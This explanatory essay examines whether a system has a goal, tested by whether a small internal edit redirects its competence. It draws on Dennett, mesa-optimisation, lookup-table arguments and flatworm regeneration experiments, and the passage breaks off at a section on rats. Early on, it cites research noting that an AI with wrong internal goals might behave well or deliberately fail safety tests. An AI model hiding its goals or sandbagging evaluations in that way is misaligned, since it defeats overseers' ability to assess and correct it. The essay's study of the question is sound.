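# Retargetability as a test of whether a system has a goal

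## Behavioural and mechanistic accounts of having a goal

If a computer program always reaches the exit of a maze, does it have the goal of reaching the exit? Philosophers and AI researchers give two kinds of answer. On a behavioural account, the program has the goal if assuming so is the best way to predict what it does. On a mechanistic account, a goal is a part of the system that a separate process in the system pursues, so the answer depends on how the program works inside. Retargetability is a mechanistic idea. If a tiny change inside the program made it travel just as reliably to some other square, the change would seem to have replaced something worth calling a goal.

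The two accounts can give different answers about a system's goals when an observer has seen only some of its behaviour, as is usual with AI. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an AI system with the wrong internal goals could still behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals.

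### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through the circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as built and follows its program step by step. From the intentional stance, one works out which move would be best, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to make it. By 1971, only the intentional stance was practical for the best chess programs, which had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. People predict animals the same way. They can tell, without studying mouse brains, that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

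At that point Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer works, not that it really has them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

Dennett's account seems to give everything a goal. He noted that a lectern behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew it would stay put. But then whether a system has a goal might seem to depend on who is predicting its behaviour. Martians with a complete physics could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement without mentioning goals. Dennett replied that they would still miss something real. Countless different movements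 and sounds could have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires identifies what they have in common.

For Dennett, the pattern in behaviour is objective. Whether a matching pattern inside the head produces it is a separate empirical question, and he warned against confusing the two. He expected some version of the inner pattern to be found in people, but thought this far from certain. The mechanistic account of goals is about that inner pattern.

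### Measuring goals from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares with cheese at the left or the right, and moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. To find out how well the goal "get the cheese" predicts this, give the mouse a utility U of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Then construct a range of imaginary mice that pursue U with different degrees of skill, each behaving as randomly as its average score allows. Such a mouse, in situation s, takes action d with a probability proportional to

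exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from that action and β sets its skill. At β = 0 it flips a coin, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The measure takes the β that best predicts the real mouse and asks how much better this prediction does than a coin flip:

score = max over β of E[log p(d | s) − log ½],

where p(d | s) is the predicted probability of the action that the mouse actually takes. For the 80 percent mouse the best β is log 2. The prediction then earns an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for the coin, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows. (So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β may be negative.)

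Only the probabilities of the moves enter this formula, so any mechanism that produces the same moves as the mouse's brain gets the same score. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thought to measure, and two nearly identical decision rules can get very different scores if one early difference sends them into different parts of their environment. MacDermott and colleagues took these last two weaknesses as signs that mechanistic methods could have advantages, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also works from external behaviour alone, treats the stance as optional and calls into question whether such methods can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

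### A goal as a compact part of the mechanism

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a 2021 post from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains the alternative with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several permitted next states, and accepts a string if any sequence of permitted moves ends in an accepting state.

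For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings. It tracks all the states the first machine could be in, which can take many more states. To recognise strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

So the strings a machine accepts are not enough to tell which kind it is. The post calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that the nondeterministic description of its inputs and outputs is the simpler one, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions really branch. The 1,024-state machine is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. A commenter fairly objected that no real device branches in this way, but the analogy needs only two machines that have the same inputs and outputs and work differently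 inside. Similarly, the maze program could be easiest to describe as pursuing the exit even though nothing inside it represents the exit.

By the post's definition, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if it separates into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The goal should also be a relatively compact part of the mechanism. The post sets no threshold for compactness, but some such requirement is needed because otherwise one could call a program's whole list of instructions its goal and the loop that carries them out the process pursuing it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about behaviour in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observing that any object, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else.

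Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its structure, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition because only its designer did any searching.

### Two programs, one route

Two programs solve a maze without loops. The first stores an arrow for every square and follows the arrows. The second stores a map and the coordinates of the exit. Before moving, it searches the map by following a corridor to its end, backing up to the last untried turning, and repeating this until it finds the stored coordinates. Then it walks the route it has found. The two programs make identical moves from every starting point because a maze without loops has only one direct route from any square to the exit.

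Another comment on the 2021 post makes the correct objection that two such maze-solvers behave alike only in the situations someone has tested. If both programs are given the map of a new maze, the one with the stored arrows will walk into walls. But testing more mazes cannot fully distinguish the two kinds of solver, because a big enough table can hold arrows for every maze in the test. If someone wrote the program by hand, one can tell which kind it is by reading the code. Most modern AI systems come from training, and one can learn little from their human-written code about which kind of solver the training produced.

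A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Reward is a number that a scoring rule gives the agent for its results, such as 1 for reaching the exit. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those that led to more reward more likely. Search means generating possible plans or outputs and picking those that do best by some standard. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimiser, or learned internal optimiser, if it runs a search with an objective of its own. The term refers to the whole network, not to a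 smaller agent inside it.

Training a network on a reward does not guarantee that the network's objective, if it has one, matches that reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things would get the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two agents would competently head for different places.

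Does training tend to produce stored rules or search? The same authors offer a toy model. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation to spend, and the environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits, and training must spread the remainder over all N versions. Each version then benefits from

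(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so variety favours search. Even a single maze might do it, if training favours short programs, because a list of turns for a long enough maze takes up more room than a general path-finding routine. A penalty on running time pulls the other way. The model makes many simplifying assumptions, as its authors say, and it yields a tendency at most. It can't tell anyone what a particular network learned.

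### From reading the mechanism to changing it

*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a short defence of the behavioural view, concedes that checking whether a system has goals probably requires knowledge of its structure. The behavioural and mechanistic accounts can also be combined. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) examine a policy's internals while basing their definition on the intentional stance.

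Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids written out as text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and it identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Someone who saw only the moves might have attributed these mistakes to a weak or missing goal, but the model could have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the grid.

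Yet a probe can find information that the system doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer at the formatting tokens, where the probe had found its map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once and at other positions in the text.

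This kind of replacement, known as activation patching, worked much better in a different setting. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model multi-step programming tasks. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose outputs carried the next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They then copied those outputs from a run in one programming language into a run in another. The model wrote the copied step in the second run's language, with a mean success rate of about 87 percent, counting partial implementations. Unlike the probe's success alone, this is evidence that the outputs help direct what the model does next.

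Another advantage of changing the mechanism is that nobody needs to know beforehand what goals look like in general. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tested whether a classifier could identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that one goal can be implemented in very many ways, and they doubt that goals need to be internal at all. An experimenter can at least edit one particular system without finding a signature common to all of them.

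*The ground of optimization* describes physical systems that tend towards a small set of end states from many starting points, despite disturbances. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is part of such a system, and so is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers can make it take the vase somewhere else, but a comparably small change generally won't make the ball settle in a new place. The essay calls this difference retargetability and uses it to compare optimising systems, without claiming that it determines which of them have goals.

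The two maze programs differ in the same way. Overwriting one pair of coordinates sends the searching program to a new square, but sending the other program there requires redirecting every arrow along the route between the old exit and the new one. A system's target is the outcome that its behaviour brings about, or that an edit is meant to make it bring about. Its competence is how reliably and efficiently it reaches a target from varied starting conditions. Under the retargetability test, which is a mechanistic test by intervention, a system has a goal if a small internal edit redirects its competence to a different target. An internal edit changes the system's stored state, weights or activations, not its inputs or its training.

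## What the retargetability test requires

Stated exactly, the test has four conditions:

1. The edit is internal, so it leaves the system's inputs, surroundings and training alone.
2. The edit is small compared with the cost of building, from nothing, the competence to reach the new target.
3. Competence survives the edit. From the same range of starting conditions, the system reaches the new target about as reliably and efficiently as it reached the old one.
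4. A systematic rule supplies such an edit for each of many targets.

This report reconstructs the test from several sources, none of which gives it in this form. *The ground of optimization* supplies the requirements that the edit be small and that the system's competence survive it. The essay's "system" includes the vase and the room as well as the robot, so requiring the edit to be internal makes this test stricter than the essay's account.

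*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* adds the requirement of many targets. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together by fixed rules, and a pattern is any arrangement of live and dead cells. The post defines a pattern p as retargetable for a set G of possible goals if there is a set C of contexts such that, for every goal in G, some small change to p gives a pattern that achieves that goal in every context in C. C must be the same for every goal, just as the list above requires the same range of starting conditions.

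The definition requires only that suitable changes exist, however hard they are to find. The idea of a rule comes from *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), which describes planning processes that accept any goal from a broad class. Passing in a different goal redirects such a process.

### A path-finder and a table

In one example, two programs move one square at a time across a 13 × 13 grid with no walls inside it. From any starting square, both reach the top right corner by a shortest route.

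The path-finder stores the column and row of its target, in 4 bits each. At every step it compares them with its own position. If the columns differ it moves sideways, and otherwise it moves up or down. Overwriting the 8 bits sends it to any of the 169 squares, again by a shortest route.

The table lists a move for each square. Each move is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole table takes 338. Shortest routes to the top right corner use only moves up and to the right, while those to the bottom left use only moves down and to the left. Sending the table's program to the opposite corner therefore requires changing all 167 entries outside the two corners.

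A smaller edit works if detours are acceptable. Suppose the table sends the program right along its row to the edge of the grid, and then up. Reversing the 24 entries that lead from the bottom left corner along the bottom row and up the right-hand edge makes every route end in the bottom left corner. But if the program starts one square above this new target, it crosses the whole grid, goes down one square and comes all the way back, which takes 25 moves instead of 1. The average route grows from about 12 moves to about 23. Competence therefore has to include efficiency as well as reliability.

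The difference between the programs grows with the size of the grid. On a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares, a pair of coordinates takes 20 bits and a table takes 2 million.

### What goes wrong without each condition

If the edit does not have to be internal, any device that responds to its input passes the test. A pocket calculator, for example, would acquire the goal of displaying 14 when someone types 7 × 2. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, built as a pattern of cells. If the machine computes a function f, it produces f(7) when 7 is written on its input tape and f(8) when 8 is written there. The post counts changing the input as retargeting because the change to the tape is small by every measure it considers.

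The test has to limit the size of the change, because one can redirect anything by rebuilding it. The 338-bit table, for example, reaches the opposite corner once someone overwrites it with a new table. But there are several ways to measure the size of a change, and they give different results. The Game of Life post lists the number of cells changed, the area they cover and the Kolmogorov complexity of the change, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rotating a glider gun, a pattern that fires a stream of small moving patterns in one direction, changes many cells, but the instruction to rotate it is short. *The ground of optimization* gives a similar example, a tree, which it ranks between the robot and the ball. Changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require making the same genetic change in all of its cells at once.

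Length of description is a poor measure of an edit in the retargetability test. "Fill the table with shortest routes to column 4, row 9" is a short instruction, and an equally short one exists for every other square, so the table would pass. But whoever carries out the instruction has to find the routes, so the competence comes from them and not from the table. The measure should therefore include the work of finding the edit for each new target, but not the work of discovering where a program keeps its coordinates, which an experimenter does once and can then use for every target.

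The test must require that a system remain competent after it is changed, because otherwise breaking the system would count as redirecting it. *The ground of optimization* points out that overwriting a variable in a running web server will often crash it or produce a wrong answer. Many small changes to a robot would leave it inert, and an inert robot reliably ends up in one place, which could be mistaken for a new goal.

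Finally, being able to redirect a system to a few targets is only weak evidence that it has a goal. The slightest push sends a ball balanced on a ridge into one of two valleys, where it reliably settles, but it can't be sent anywhere else. Similarly, rotating the grid table, arrows included, by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn sends its program to one of the other three corners, but this simple rule doesn't work for the remaining 165 squares. Nobody has established how many targets are enough. The Game of Life post treats retargetability as a matter of degree, which increases when the possible goals are more numerous and more interesting, when smaller changes are enough to switch between them, and when this works in a wider range of contexts.

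### A collection of tables with an index

A program could store a separate table for each of the 169 squares and use an 8-bit index to determine which table it follows. The tables take 169 × 338 = 57,122 bits. This program meets all four conditions. The index is internal, its 8 bits are few compared with the 338 bits of a new table, every route is still a shortest route, and one rule, "write the target's number in the index", works for every square. Yet the program only repeats moves that someone or something else worked out beforehand.

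*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires the goal to be a compact part of the mechanism. This doesn't exclude the collection, because an index into the collection is as compact as a pair of coordinates, and most of the mechanism's bulk lies outside the index.

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of an hour or less in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin like the present one, picks one at random and types its next line. It would pass an hour-long test, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays is the programmers'.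 He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He added that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary, so the problem is not only that the machine copies people.

The collection of tables raises a similar problem for a test that already looks inside the system. An experimenter can find a small part that controls the target and still not know whether the rest of the system pursues that target. The collection is also much easier to build than Block's machine, because its 169 tables fit in about 7 kilobytes. By a rough estimate, Block's machine would need 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible.

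### Should the competence be compact and shared?

One response is to tighten the test by requiring the competence to be compact and shared between targets. The path-finder makes the same comparison whatever its target is, whereas each entry in the collection serves one starting square and one target.

Some programs fall between the collection and the path-finder. The direction of a shortest route depends only on the target's horizontal and vertical displacement, so a single table can cover all 169 targets by listing a move for each pair of displacements from −12 to +12. It has 625 entries and takes 1,250 bits. Only the signs of the two displacements matter, so nine entries, or 18 bits, are enough. With a little arithmetic added, the nine-entry table is the path-finder. Each entry covers one combination of square and target in the collection, an average of 46 in the displacement table, and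 about 3,200 in the nine-entry table.

So sharing comes in degrees, and an experimenter can look for it by damaging the programs. Altering one entry in the collection can spoil routes to only one target. Altering the nine-entry table's move for targets above and to the right makes the program go wrong for every such target on the grid. Enlarging the grid to 14 × 14 also distinguishes the programs. The path-finder needs no change, because 4 bits can number up to 16 rows or columns. The collection needs 27 new tables and 27 new entries in each old one, and grows to 76,832 bits.

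Size alone can sometimes rule a table out. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the smallest table that still has a separate entry for each input and output. If a table has N entries, all different, then even an ideal code needs

N log₂ N bits

to store them. A table of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would take about 22,000 bits. If a 20,000-bit program gives all 1,000 answers correctly, it isn't such a table, although it may still compute something other than the function it appears to. A commenter objected that the line between tables and calculation is arbitrary, since a program may simplify its input first and look up the result. The author's reply was that one can point to a row for every input in a true table and can't do so in a mixed program. That seems right, but it leaves most real software in the middle, with some calculation and some stored answers. Stored answers needn't count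 against a system, either. johnswentworth notes that saving the solutions to common subproblems speeds up planning for many different goals.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* considers when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, meaning a model of the world, a planning component and a representation of values. It suggests excluding lookup tables either by capping the length of the system's description or by requiring good performance across more environments than a table has entries for. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a result of the second kind for policies built as finite automata. It scores a policy by adding up its chances of success over all the goals and starting states in an environment, then lets the environment grow without limit. A finite table must take some default action for any input it doesn't list, so its score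 eventually grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. A policy whose score grows faster than that of every one-action policy therefore can't be a table, and its automaton must contain at least two loops associated with different actions. As the post acknowledges, this is far from showing that the policy has a goal, but it does show that the policy treats some inputs alike.

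Block anticipated a repair along these lines. Someone might define intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation without an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. He made three replies:

- The new definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on internal processing.
- It faces a dilemma. If a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, and if it must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not.
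- It is ad hoc, and new counterexamples may call for new amendments.

The concession does not weaken a mechanistic test. The dilemma is harder to answer, because nobody has said how much of the process must be shared across goals. The charge of being ad hoc can be answered, because there is a reason to require sharing that doesn't depend on lookup tables. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates a goal from the process that pursues it, and a system that stores a separate set of moves for each goal hardly has such a process.

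The requirement has to concern sharing directly, because a ban on exponential growth would not rule out all memorisation. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that forbidding exponential storage amounts to forbidding memorisation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that, since a finite table can reproduce any conversation of limited length, the serious question is whether the resources needed grow exponentially with the length or only polynomially, like a fixed power of it. On an n × n grid, however, the collection of tables takes about 2n⁴ bits, which is polynomial growth, and it is still pure memorisation.

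### Or is a thin sense of "goal" enough?

The other response is to let the collection pass the test. It would then have a goal in the thin sense that one small part of it determines where it ends up from any starting square.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott supports this view with an argument in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He points out that nobody needs to compose the replies in Block's table. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn that program into the table, much as programmers make software faster by calculating answers in advance. McDermott thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. The collection of tables could likewise be made by running the path-finder once for every pair of squares and saving its moves. This would make the program faster, and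 it would be strange if that took away its goal.

But something is lost, since the collection can't cope with a fourteenth column, and McDermott allows that the table might have a shorter lifespan than the original program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* takes a different line against Block, arguing that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Someone who took the same view of the grid programs could say that the failure in the fourteenth column is what matters, and that we can see it without looking inside. That is true once the grid has grown, but until then the two programs behave identically, and we can tell which one will fail only by looking inside them.

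The better response depends on the purpose of ascribing a goal. The thin sense is enough to predict where the program will go on this grid, but predicting what it will do with a new target or in new surroundings requires knowing whether the competence is shared. AI systems regularly encounter situations that nobody tested, so the stricter requirement is usually more useful for them.

### A navigation program with no destination

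Requiring shared competence doesn't help with another hard case. A new car's navigation program can plan a route to any address, but nobody has entered one yet. Writing an address into its memory is a small internal edit, the resulting routes are good, and the same rule works for every address. The program therefore passes the test while it has no destination, so passing is not enough for having a goal.

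The program can be said to fail the test because an edit can't redirect competence to a different target when there was no target before. That verdict is right here, but the results of the edits don't show whether a program already had a target. Consider the grid path-finder again. Its 8 bits can hold 256 patterns, of which 169 stand for squares and 87 stand for nothing. Suppose it stays put whenever it holds one of those 87. Writing in the coordinates of a square sends the program there whatever the memory held before, so edits have the same results in an idle path-finder as in one on its way to a corner.

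Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities fits this case. A disposition, roughly, is a set of facts about which outputs follow which inputs. A capacity also depends on internal conditions that may not currently hold, which is why a paralysed person can have the capacity to answer a question without being disposed to answer it. Similarly, an idle path-finder has the capacity to head for any square without being disposed to head for one. General-purpose search can likewise take in any goal from a broad class but needn't have received one.

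Passing the test therefore shows that a system has the capacity to hold goals. Whether it holds one now, and which, is a separate question, and one has to read the content of the relevant part to answer it. (Failing doesn't settle the matter either, since some systems seem to have goals that no small edit could change.)

Editing the memory can also help an experimenter read the target it originally held. By writing in one pattern after another and recording where the path-finder goes, the experimenter builds a key that matches patterns to destinations. If 0011 1000 sends the path-finder to column 4, row 9, and its memory held 0011 1000 before the experiment began, then column 4, row 9 was its target. The key covers only patterns that the experimenter has tried or can work out from the rule. The experimenter also has to check that the stored pattern was controlling behaviour at the time, because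 a navigation program can keep an old address in memory while it is switched off. The obvious way to check is to watch where the unedited system goes from several starting points.

### Input, internal edit and training reward

Suppose training has produced a neural network that walks to a flag on the grid. We could make it walk somewhere else by moving the flag in its input, by editing the activations or weights that encode the target, or by retraining it with a reward for reaching a different square. The retargetability test concerns only the second method, the internal edit.

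If the network's goal was to reach the flag, moving the flag changes only where the network pursues that goal. Similarly, a language model that obeys a new instruction may have had the goal of following instructions all along. Redirecting a system by changing its input shows that its behaviour depends on the input, which is also true of the pocket calculator.

Some inputs leave a lasting change inside the system. Typing an address into a navigation program can store exactly the bits that an experimenter would have written to its memory directly. But typing may also change other parts of the memory, so a successful change of route doesn't show which part holds the destination. Rerouting the program by changing only one part is evidence that the destination is stored there.

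An input that can redirect a system is also a weakness. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggests that it may be hard for a pattern to be both retargetable and robust, since its surroundings might accidentally make the change that redirects it. The Turing machine, for example, is not robust to anything that alters its input tape.

Changing the reward redirects the training process. The change may take only one line of code, but retraining can alter every weight in the network. Retraining could also rewrite all 338 bits of a grid table for one corner after another. Success would show that the training procedure can produce competence at many targets, but not whether any of the resulting systems has a goal. Parametric retargetability, the broader property in theorems about power-seeking, does cover such changes to the procedure that selects a policy.

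Retraining and editing can overlap. A short extra round of training might change only a few weights, which would make it a small internal edit like any other. But if each new target needs its own round of training, one has to find a new edit every time, and compare that work with the work of training a network for the new target from scratch.

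## Set points in regenerating animals and devalued rewards in animal learning

A household thermostat meets all four conditions of the retargetability test. It stores a temperature, its set point, and turns the heating on whenever its sensor reads below it. If someone changes the set point from 18 to 21 degrees, the same sensor, switch and boiler keep the room at 21 about as steadily as they kept it at 18. Changing the number takes far less work than building a heating system. Like the grid path-finder, the thermostat makes the same comparison whatever its target is, and this rule covers every temperature within the boiler's power.

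Nobody designed flatworms or rats, so we can't look up whether they have set points or where those set points are. Biologists and psychologists have nonetheless run similarly structured experiments on both.

### Rewriting a set point without rebuilding the machine

The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Mechanical clocks rank lowest, because changing what a clock does means altering its parts, which takes detailed knowledge of how they work. Thermostats and other homeostatic circuits, which hold some quantity steady, rank higher. To redirect one, an engineer has to know how to read and write its set point, but not how the circuit will reach it. Animals rank higher still, because rewards and punishments can train them, and people rank highest, because an argument can change their minds.

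On this view, it is useful to treat a system as goal-directed when someone can rewrite its set point without rebuilding the machinery that reaches it. Levin holds that experiments should decide which way of treating a system gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge, and that the answer may depend on the observer. The criterion therefore resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but adds interventions. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* also holds that pursuing a goal requires distinct mechanisms for measuring the current state, storing the set point and reducing the difference between them.

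Many people would object that a thermostat doesn't really have goals. Levin answers that goals must have evolved from minimal versions of themselves, and that simple homeostatic circuits are an ideal candidate for the most basic version. However, goals could have evolved from circuits that had none. Similarly, eyes presumably evolved from light-sensitive cells, but it doesn't follow that a light-sensitive cell is a very simple eye.

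Longreads (2026) reports that critics also accuse Levin of making unfalsifiable claims and using words in ways that make them meaningless. But Levin notes that one can explore the biological hypotheses without accepting the wider claims about minds. Experiments can test whether a brief intervention can change what an animal regrows.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If a worm loses its head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and stops growing when the worm is complete. Levin compares the form at which growth stops to a set point, and thinks the tissue stores it partly as a pattern of voltages. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells influence each other's voltages through channels called gap junctions. Cells near a planarian's head are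 normally depolarised, meaning their insides are less negative than those of cells near the tail.

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical planarians. They kept the trunks in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions, for three days and then moved them to spring water. The drug washes out of the tissue within a day and causes no mutations. Three weeks after the cut, 25 percent of the nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, 72 percent looked normal, and about 3 percent had turned into shapes without eyes.

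The change lasted. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. Repeated cutting over several months, until the worms were too small to cut, gave the same result. *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* points out that this implies some kind of memory, because a trunk from a two-headed worm can have the same structure as a trunk from a normal one, yet grow into a different animal.

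The treated worms that looked normal had changed too. Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, and 23 percent of 155 grew two heads. Untreated trunks of this size never do. The proportion stayed close to a quarter in later rounds, and two-headed worms never went back to one head on their own. At that rate, more than half of the treated lines would be two-headed after three rounds of cutting, since 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

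The researchers compared these normal-looking worms with untreated ones. They found no hidden head tissue and no difference in the activity of a gene that marks the start of a head, the activity of another that marks a tail, or the distribution of dividing stem cells. But a dye that reveals voltage showed that the tails of the treated worms, unlike those of untreated worms, were depolarised much like heads. The dye reaches only about the outermost 50 micrometres. The measurements also focused on worms that went on to grow two heads, so they don't establish how the pattern differed in treated worms that regrew only one.

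If the voltage pattern helps to determine what grows, changing it should make two-headed worms grow back with one head. Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and soaked them in a drug that makes planarian cells more negative inside. Of these, 34 percent grew back with one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 control worms, given only the solvent, stayed two-headed. The drug also reduced the share of normal-looking treated worms that grew a second head from about a quarter to 1 percent.

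For Levin, a treated worm with one head and two depolarised ends holds a false memory of what a correct worm looks like. It is like a thermostat whose set point has been raised while the room is still cold. The worm's target body now differs from its present one, but only an injury reveals the difference. Having two heads doesn't by itself mean that the target has changed, though. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* studied a kind of microscopic flatworm that sometimes grows a second head spontaneously, and found that the two-headed worms do not pass the condition on.

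### A new target or a built-in switch?

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that octanol merely switches the worm between body plans it already contains. Durant and colleagues themselves call the mechanism a bistable switch. Planarian genetics also supports the sceptic. Pascual-Carreras, Marín-Barba and colleagues (2023) note in *Wnt/β-catenin signalling is required for pole-specific chromatin remodeling during planarian regeneration* that the same field of cells can regrow either a head or a tail, depending on a chemical signalling pathway called Wnt. *An insight into planarian regeneration* describes how silencing one gene in this pathway produces heads at any wound, while silencing the pathway's inhibitors produces tails in the wrong places.

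A trunk has two wounds, and each can become a head or a tail. Experimenters have produced all four possible results: a normal worm, one with two heads, one with no head, and one facing the other way. Two bits are enough to choose among the four, so the worm might contain something like the index in the collection of tables, with very few entries.

A small edit can redirect a system only because the system already has the competence to reach the new target, so the lack of instructions in the edit doesn't count against a goal. A change in voltage doesn't specify how to build a head, just as the coordinates in the grid path-finder don't specify how to reach a square. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* makes the same point about frogs, which don't normally regrow lost legs. After a suitable electrical trigger, they regrew legs with working muscles, toes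 and toenails, although the trigger specified none of these.

There is good evidence that growing animals have such competence. Levin's group made tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in about the right positions. A fixed sequence of movements would have left them in the wrong places.

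The flatworm experiments don't yet meet the condition of many targets. They go beyond the four arrangements of heads and tails, since *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made another species of planarian regrow heads shaped like those of other existing species. But the same treatment gave different shapes in different worms, so the experimenter couldn't choose one. Nobody in these experiments picked an arbitrary body and found the voltage pattern that would produce it.

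Octanol may also not set a new target at all. Durant and colleagues propose that healthy worms maintain a front-to-back signal that suppresses random outcomes, and that the treatment breaks this signal down. The one-in-four ratio would then be the result of chance once the signal is gone. *Continuum percolation theory of epimorphic regeneration* (2017) gives a similar account of worms that regrow in an external electric field. In its model, losing the difference between front and back produces the two-headed form because that form is more symmetrical, and a stronger field reverses the worm entirely. This looks more like removing a thermostat's setting than changing it from 18 to 21. The drug that restored one-headed growth is better evidence of control because it moved the worms towards a particular stable outcome, although it worked in only about a third of them.

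Deer antlers come closer to having many targets. Levin writes that deer farmers have long known that a wound to an antler can make an extra branch grow at the same place in later years, after the original antlers have fallen off. The position of the wound systematically determines the position of the branch, though each change adds only one branch to an otherwise ordinary antler. Levin also predicted in 2022 that experimenters could use rewards and punishments to train tissues to grow into specific shapes. If that works for shapes the experimenter chooses, the result would be much harder to dismiss as a switch.

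### Why does the rat press the lever?

A hungry rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever soon presses it often. It may press because it has learned that pressing produces food and it wants the food, which psychologists call a goal-directed action. Or the pressing may be a habit, in which past rewards have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the lever triggers the movement whether or not the rat wants the food. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat is hungry and the pellets keep coming.

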